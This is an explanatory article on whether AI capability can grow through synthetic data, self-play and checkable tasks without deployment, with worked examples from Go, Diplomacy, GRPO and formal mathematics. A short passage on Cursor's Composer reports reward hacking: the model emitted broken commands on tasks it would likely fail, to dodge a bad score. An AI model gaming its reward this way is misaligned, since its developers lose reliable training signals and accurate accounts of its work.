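# Can AI labs grow capability without deployment? Synthetic data, self-play and checkable tasks as substitutes for real-world experience

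## What is deployment experience, and what could replace it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities before release, when their makers train them on text, exercises and simulated tasks. After release, a model does real work and could learn from some of what happens, such as when a user rejects an answer, a program crashes, or a client wants something the exercises didn't cover. Deployment experience is the information that a model's makers gain, and could train on, because the model does real work for real users or acts in the physical world.

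AI companies make little use of deployment experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, host Dwarkesh Patel says they are betting instead that training a model on millions of tasks that a computer can check will give it general problem-solving skill. Researchers disagree about how well this training will work beyond programming and mathematics, where it has worked best.

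### Training before release

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). When a prediction is off, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units influence one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of human writing but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

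Post-training makes the model useful. Part of it is imitation of good examples, but the part most relevant here is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from people, who pick the answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. A complete attempt is called a rollout. If the verifier accepts 30 of a model's 100 rollouts on a problem, the pass rate is 30%, and training then makes attempts like those 30 more likely.

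Once a model is deployed, developers use complaints and performance figures from customers to fix faults, so no large lab works in complete isolation from its users. The dispute is over how much of a model's ability has to come from users.

### What a deployed model meets

According to Patel, only deployment reveals what is going on in the organisations that use the model, what people want it for, and which mistakes it tends to make there. Without that knowledge, Patel writes, the model resembles a brilliant graduate student who has never done an internship.

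Take what people want. A request rarely contains all of it, and the missing part often surfaces in the next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, built a training method on this. In their example a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method puts the complaint in front of the model and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. Training then discourages the tokens that look worse in hindsight and encourages those that look better. For token *y<sub>i</sub>* the signal is

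log π(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *o*, *y<sub><i</sub>*) − log π(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *y<sub><i</sub>*)

where π is the probability the model assigns, *x* the conversation so far, *o* the user's next message and *y<sub><i</sub>* the answer up to that token. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, the small open model Qwen3-8B raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that pits its answers against a reference model's, from 49.3% to 51.9%. That is a small gain. But the logs carried no ratings, and the users in them had been talking to older OpenAI models, so there was usable information in material that developers normally discard.

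Customers' reactions also show which mistakes matter to them. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model partly on those reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the new version for unexpected declines in performance, and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

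Composer had already trained in simulated coding environments. Its makers say this worked very well, but that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." The simulation gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance in the real setting. Code is among the easiest things to simulate, so modest gains at Cursor are a poor guide to how much real feedback would add in fields such as sales or nursing.

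Models can also exploit live feedback. Cursor at first excluded examples with invalid commands from Composer's training. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a bad score. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was designed to measure. It also happens in simulated practice, where there are no customer complaints to expose it.

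How an organisation works is probably the hardest of Patel's items to capture. A new employee learns how the parts of a firm fit together, how to get along with its people and systems, and where projects usually go wrong. Much of this is tacit, and it varies between firms. Patel points out that models that do learn from live use learn the same thing from everybody. Cursor's autocomplete model, for instance, learns which suggested edits people accept from more than 400 million requests a day, and no single firm could supply that much data about its own habits. The obstacle is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need a lot of data to reach a given level of skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more.

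### Three substitutes

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program writes or transforms, rather than data recorded from people or the world. A developer might have a strong model rewrite web pages as clear lessons, or produce worked answers for a smaller model to imitate. In mathematics, a model can generate many problems with solutions, and the developer keeps only those whose solutions pass a check. This is practical because checking a mathematical answer is easier than finding one.

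In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself or another model training alongside it, or on problems set by one of these. The method became known through board games, where a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Most language tasks have no opponent, so researchers assign roles instead. A proposer, which some papers call a challenger or conjecturer, sets problems, and a solver attempts them. Researchers hope the problems will get harder as the solver improves, without anyone outside the process having to write new ones.

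Practice on checkable tasks is RLVR on a large scale. The developer builds an environment for the model to practise in, made up of the actions the model can take and the software or simulation that responds to them. Transformer compares these environments to videogames. The task must be replayable as well as verifiable, meaning that the developer can reset it and run many identical copies side by side. Patel calls such tasks "grindable". Adding a missing feature to a software project qualifies, since a thousand agents can each work on their own copy. Buying something on Amazon is easy to verify but can't be replayed in this way, because Amazon would detect a thousand bots at the checkout and block them.

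Developers have been widening the range of such tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the tasks were concentrated in mathematics and code early on, but that office work such as filing reports or handling spreadsheets has since grown strongly. When a task has no single correct answer, a developer can have a model score the response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

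The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have announced an "era of experience". VentureBeat quotes them as defining experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. A chess program's games against itself fit that definition, but they are not deployment experience, because they involve neither a user nor the physical world.

### Five kinds of input

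All three substitutes can do without feedback from users, but that does not mean they do without people. The things a developer can train on run from least to most dependent on the world outside the lab:

1. Data generated from nothing. A program that has only the rules of a game can play itself and produce as many games as its owner will pay to compute. Even here somebody supplied the rules.

2. Existing human text and code. This feeds pretraining, and it also supplies exercises: a developer can take a complex program that people once wrote and have the model rebuild it. The human labour is real, but it is already done.

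3. Tasks written by paid experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury. Here the lab needs new human work, though no customers.

4. Recordings of people at work. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, explains why a lab would want them: for most tasks the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to log keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and take periodic screenshots, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* (2026). An internal announcement said that models still lacked basics such as choosing from dropdown menus. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people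 across the company could get at the data, as Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) recounts.

5. Feedback from deployed models. This is deployment experience proper, and it requires a model good enough for people to give it work, and users who let the maker train on the results.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, shows how a method can do without the last of these and still need others. GitHub built the first Copilot models from publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples. It used no user feedback, but the models depended heavily on code that people had written. They therefore offer some support for the claim that AI can improve without deployment, but not for the claim that it can improve without human data. Arguments about AI progress often make both claims together, though evidence for one is frequently not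 evidence for the other.

GitHub later trained Copilot on interactions with employees of Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, and saw programmers accept more of the suggestions in several languages. The employees were using Copilot for real work, so GitHub could learn from real use without releasing anything to the public. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would also train on the interactions of individual subscribers who did not opt out. The data can include which suggestions a person accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up ratings.

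GitHub exempted its business and enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) similarly lets the company train on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allow it, but the change did not apply to its commercial services. A model can therefore be widely used inside firms while its maker learns little about how those firms work.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

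In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of shortage a lab can face. He credits the division to Herbie Bradley.

A lab short on quantity needs more of the same kind of data, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty. If the problem is quality, the data shows the right skill done poorly, and one remedy would be expert-written step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. If the problem is coverage, the data leaves out some skills entirely. Davidson's example is a dataset full of finished Excel financial models that doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

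The substitutes do not help equally with quantity, quality and coverage. A model can increase quantity by writing many variations on material it has already mastered, and a verifier can raise quality by discarding the bad ones. Coverage is harder to improve, because a model that has never seen a kind of work is badly placed to invent realistic examples of it. Better sample efficiency would reduce the amount of data a lab has to collect, but the model would still need some data to learn from. Recordings and deployment therefore look hardest to replace as sources of coverage.

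### Why it matters

Davidson expects developers to scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI software, and so themselves, without more hardware. On this view, AI would learn the thousands of particular jobs in the economy only afterwards. But Reed thinks broad superintelligence has to wait for slow and expensive deployment, and Patel expects learning on the job to become the main way models improve.

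If the substitutes are good enough, AI could advance very quickly inside a few companies without outsiders noticing much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already counts systems that companies use only internally among the things outsiders know least about. If the substitutes are not good enough, progress can go only as fast as adoption, which depends on whether hospitals, manufacturers and banks buy these systems and agree to share what happens when they use them. Transformer describes a fast view, in which automated AI research transforms the world within months, and a slow view, in which that takes perhaps five years, 20 or more. Reed adds that in the slow case the owners of such data have more bargaining power than they realise, and that policymakers' growing attention to what AI companies do in private may be misplaced.

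## Why did self-play work in Go and chess?

Board games are the clearest case of programs learning from data they made themselves. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and from games against itself, and became far stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A successor, AlphaZero, used the same method to become very strong at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Neither program learned from human games or from users, so both are evidence that AI can improve without human data and without deployment. How far this evidence applies beyond board games depends on which parts of learning the games made easy.

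### From one position to a better network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random weights. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes in a position and outputs *p*, a set of probabilities for the possible moves, and *v*, a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move.

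Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and it puts *v* at 0.1, a slight advantage. Before choosing, the program looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds that value to a running average, *Q*, for every move along the line. At each step the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest total of

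*Q*(*a*) + *k* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

where *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *k* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Early on, the network's probabilities steer the search. Later, the results do.

Say that after 100 simulations the search has tried A 60 times with an average value of 0.05, B 19 times with an average of 0.30, and C 21 times with an average of 0. With *k* set to 1, the totals are about 0.13 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.14 for C, so the next simulation goes through B. If B keeps doing well, the full search might end like this:

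| Move | Network's probability (*p*) | Times tried | Share of tries (*π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 80 | 0.05 |

The last column, *π*, shows how strongly the search favors each move. Here it differs from the network's preference, and the program uses *π*. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random with the probabilities in *π*, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it plays the move it tried most often in the search.

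In this case it plays B. The same network then chooses moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. If the player who chose B wins, the result *z* for that position is +1; if that player loses, it is −1. The program stores the position together with *π* and *z*, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

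The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result. It is 0.81 when *z* is 1 and *v* is 0.1. The term −*π* · log *p* penalises the network for giving low probability to moves the search favoured. It is 1.36 in the example, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term, scaled by a constant *c* of only 0.0001, penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

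After the update, the network gives move B a slightly higher probability and rates the position slightly higher. The player may have won despite B, but such accidents tend to cancel out over millions of games.

Self-play works because a search guided by the network plays much better than the network alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final network rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Training teaches the network to reach, without searching, the conclusions that took the search 1,600 simulations, so the next search starts from a better network. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains that each round improves the program only slightly, but also improves the games from which the next round learns.

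### Games, hours and results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, the second time with a larger network. The counts of AlphaZero's training games below come from a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero's match results come from their final 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

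| Program | Training games | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |

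AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo relied on evaluation rules people had refined by hand. AlphaZero also learned Go, in 13 days, and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

To test whether human games would have helped, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This shows that a program limited to copying people can fall well short of one that learns through self-play. It doesn't show that starting from human games would have hurt, because the comparison was only between self-play and pure imitation.

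The training times in the table are short because DeepMind used a great deal of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play games and 16 newer ones to train the network on those games, so nearly all the chips were there to produce data. Self-play let DeepMind replace human experience with computing power, which it could buy.

Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Its learning algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

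### What the games supplied

The programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, which its search used to work out the position after every move. Assuming 200 moves per game, the three-day run involved more than 1.5 trillion simulations, none of which needed a human opponent. There was also no gap between simulation and reality, because a simulated game of Go follows the same rules as any other game of Go, whereas a driving simulator only approximates the road.

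Games also end with a clear result, though in Go this depends on the scoring rules. The usual human ways of counting are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can use to score any position.

Self-play also gives a program an equally strong opponent, a copy of itself. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and a record of only losses hardly distinguishes the better moves from the worse ones. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind let a new network start generating the games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game test against the current best. For AlphaZero, DeepMind dropped the test and always used the latest network.

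Self-play worked in Go and chess partly because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have an equilibrium strategy that is safe against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. Sound self-play algorithms converge on such a strategy in two-player zero-sum games (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*), so a program can prepare for human opponents without playing against any. The guarantee disappears when there are more players or when they need to cooperate, although self-play has also succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to help one another.

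### Diplomacy: when the other players have habits

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can hardly make progress without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version they aren't allowed to talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves, which everyone reveals at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly.

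*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human data. It was first tried on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and nearly the same rules. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA's average score was 78% after a correction for luck. The huge number of possible orders was evidently not an obstacle.

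With seven players, the result was very different. When the researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, DORA got 11% of the points, below the equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs got 1.1%. So DORA was strong when most of the other players were copies of itself, but mediocre among SearchBots. The researchers also trained DORA a second time from a different random start, and each version did badly among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

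The likely explanation is that each group had settled on its own conventions, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. Either works if everyone does it, but drivers who only practice with others who keep left won't learn that the next country keeps right. Language is the extreme case, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents that learned to communicate purely through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

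Their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, kept self-play but tied it to human habits. The researchers first trained a model, τ, to imitate the moves in a collection of human games. During self-play, each player then tried to maximise

*u* − λ · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ)

where *u* is the player's expected score, π is now the player's own set of move probabilities, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far those probabilities depart from the human model's. The number λ sets the price of departing. At zero this is ordinary self-play, and at very high values it is imitation. Diplodocus assumed a mixture of λ values when it predicted what others would do, but used a low one for its own moves. In effect it expected its rivals to play somewhat like people while it concentrated on winning. Merely starting from the imitation model was not enough, since agents trained that way drifted from human play as self-play went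 on.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each game had one AI agent and six people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it rated far above DORA.

Go and chess suggest that an agent can learn to play well without human data or deployment. In Diplomacy, the agent needed data about people to play well with them, but records of old games were enough, so it still did not need deployment. Training on records is possible only where they exist, and many workplaces have never written their conventions down.

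### A superhuman program that amateurs could beat

Go meets all the conditions, yet self-play left a serious gap there too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much like AlphaZero. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. An untrained adversary would have lost every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

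The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

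An earlier attack exploited the scoring system by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under Tromp-Taylor rules. The adversary learned this with 0.13% as much training as KataGo.

All of this is consistent with the mathematics, which applies to idealised self-play with enough computing power. Real programs visit a tiny fraction of possible positions, mostly ones that a player like themselves would reach. KataGo had evidently not learned to judge large rings of stones.

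Deployment hadn't exposed the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before an adversary trained in a lab found it. Once the attack was public, though, online players discovered further variations, and KataGo's developer added them to its training, so real use did help with the repair.

Attempts to repair this weakness only partly worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the program's self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but a newly trained one still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. For the second defence, the researchers put another copy of KataGo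 through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, beat it in 81% of games when it ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% when it ran 4,096. The third defence was a program built around a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the original attack.

The defences made attacks harder to find, but changing the type of network had not removed the flaw. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspected self-play itself, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does has little reason to explore strategies it would never choose. They suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them, or using methods that maintain a population of different players. Both would make the practice more varied, and a lab could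 do either without releasing anything.

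## How does training on checkable tasks work, and how far has it gone?

In Go, a program can use the rules to generate practice games and score them. Most language model tasks have no such rules, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a supply of problems and a verifier to check the attempts. In about two years, RLVR has helped language models progress from solving school competition problems to proving famous open problems. Researchers still disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or mostly makes them reliable at things they could already do occasionally. They also disagree about how much more it will improve models as computing power increases.

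### Eight attempts at one problem

Much of the published work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The training program gives the model a problem and collects a group of rollouts, say eight. The verifier awards each rollout *i* a reward *R<sub>i</sub>* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates each rollout's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the advantage is

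*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Suppose two of the eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two passing rollouts more likely and those of the other six less likely, in proportion to the size of their advantages.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also reinforces any unproductive steps in it. These errors in credit tend to cancel out over many problems, as they do with lucky wins in Go.

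The advantages depend on how many of the eight succeed:

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on training. But if all eight attempts at a problem pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a pass rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only sometimes, and they must keep finding harder ones as it improves.

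GRPO also limits how much the model changes at once. For each token, the program compares the new probability with the probability at the time of the rollout, and it stops rewarding increases beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a successful rollout started at a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further reward. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

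An older method, proximal policy optimisation, has the same limit on each step but trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, much as *v* did for positions in Go. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that omitting the second network saves memory, and that GRPO typically uses many more attempts per problem because it relies entirely on comparing attempts within the group.

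### DeepSeek-R1: answers only

The best-known demonstration came from DeepSeek in January 2025, and *Nature* published it that September. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. They asked it to write out its thinking and then an answer. A program compared mathematics answers with the known ones and ran code against tests. Correct answers earned one reward, and responses in the right format earned a second of equal weight. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question.

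The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% correct on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised that to 86.7%. The rollouts grew much longer during training, although the reward didn't favour length, and the model began to go back over its steps and try other approaches without having been shown how.

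DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model under heavy training tends to find ways to exploit the scorer's errors. As a result, nothing rewarded readability, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning, and later added some training on general requests, scored by models of human preference.

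R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without demonstrations from people or feedback from its own users. It is weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary in general, because the base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people, and people had written most of the problems and answers.

### AlphaProof: practising for one problem

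In mathematics, a wrong argument can still lead to the right answer. Google DeepMind avoided this problem with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, also in *Nature*.

AlphaProof closely resembles AlphaZero. Its equivalent of a board position is Lean's display of what remains to be proved, and its moves are "tactics", instructions such as "argue by induction". The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search explores the promising ones. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

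Lean can check any number of proofs, but training also requires statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each, which produced some 80 million statements. Many translations were wrong, but they could still be useful for training because a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise mathematical statement, and AlphaProof practised disproving statements as well as proving them.

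For the hardest problems, DeepMind added a second round of training. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on these variants alongside the original. The easier variants produced some successes to learn from, where the target alone would have produced only failures. This avoids the problem shown by the row of zeros in the GRPO table.

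At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 human contestants fully solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of practice, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

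### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper.

Certifying the proof took a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept it. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports further checks at the University of Waterloo, in which one checker went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an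 error. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Mathematicians do not yet understand the argument. Rubinstein's own 265-page draft guide still relies on the Lean code alone for thirteen steps. Few subjects besides mathematics have a verifier that can check work its builders do not understand. Such a verifier is very useful for training because checking does not get harder as the model surpasses the people training it.

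Alpöge's part was substantial. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for algebraic systems called function fields, and one of the proofs uses a trick with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards the right version of the full problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including a suggested length for a key chain of constructions, and by Alpöge's account it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

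Earlier mathematicians contributed too. The code builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers have written over many years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one number theorist told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### Matrix multiplication

OpenAI's main result that month needed much less steering. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the minimum to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum is exactly 9/4.

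Such a result needs both an upper and a lower bound. OpenAI had released the upper bound, a method that achieves an exponent of 2.25, on 2 October. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists several researchers who have since found their own proofs of it or extended it, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explains it for other computer scientists. The November paper supplies the lower bound, that no method can do better, by contradiction. It assumes a faster method exists and uses it to compress a certain type of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows.

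The proof of the exponent is formalised in Lean, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the code, which two proof checkers accepted. Formal checking matters because OpenAI releases so much. In October it withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

People posed the problem and, over half a century, built the theory that the model used. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People also chose what to publish. By late November, the model had received about 4,000 research problems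 and OpenAI's collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 groups, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), so most attempts evidently led to nothing that OpenAI chose to include.

### What else went into these models

The proofs show how far AI can go in a field with an excellent verifier. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. That inference depends on which methods produced the proofs, and we can't determine that from the proofs alone.

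Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Claude and OpenAI's model were first trained on a huge amount of human text, including a lot of mathematics. Their makers may also have used problems and solutions written by experts. In its October announcement, OpenAI gave the computing power used to find the proofs but didn't describe how it trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RLVR.

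User data might have contributed as well. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved another major problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a Lean proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge and putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. According to his statement, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data but did not answer the question about training.

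OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), which reports this, also stresses that nothing proves the model behind the proof was trained on their private work. Still, an unreleased model can have learned from the users of its predecessors. Its achievements therefore show what a lab can do before releasing that model, but not that the lab could have done it with no deployment at all.

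In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that AI systems improve themselves most where a formal verifier checks the work, and least where a model judges its own work. They warn that they know the leading companies' practices only from what those companies publish.

### Does the training create ability or sharpen it?

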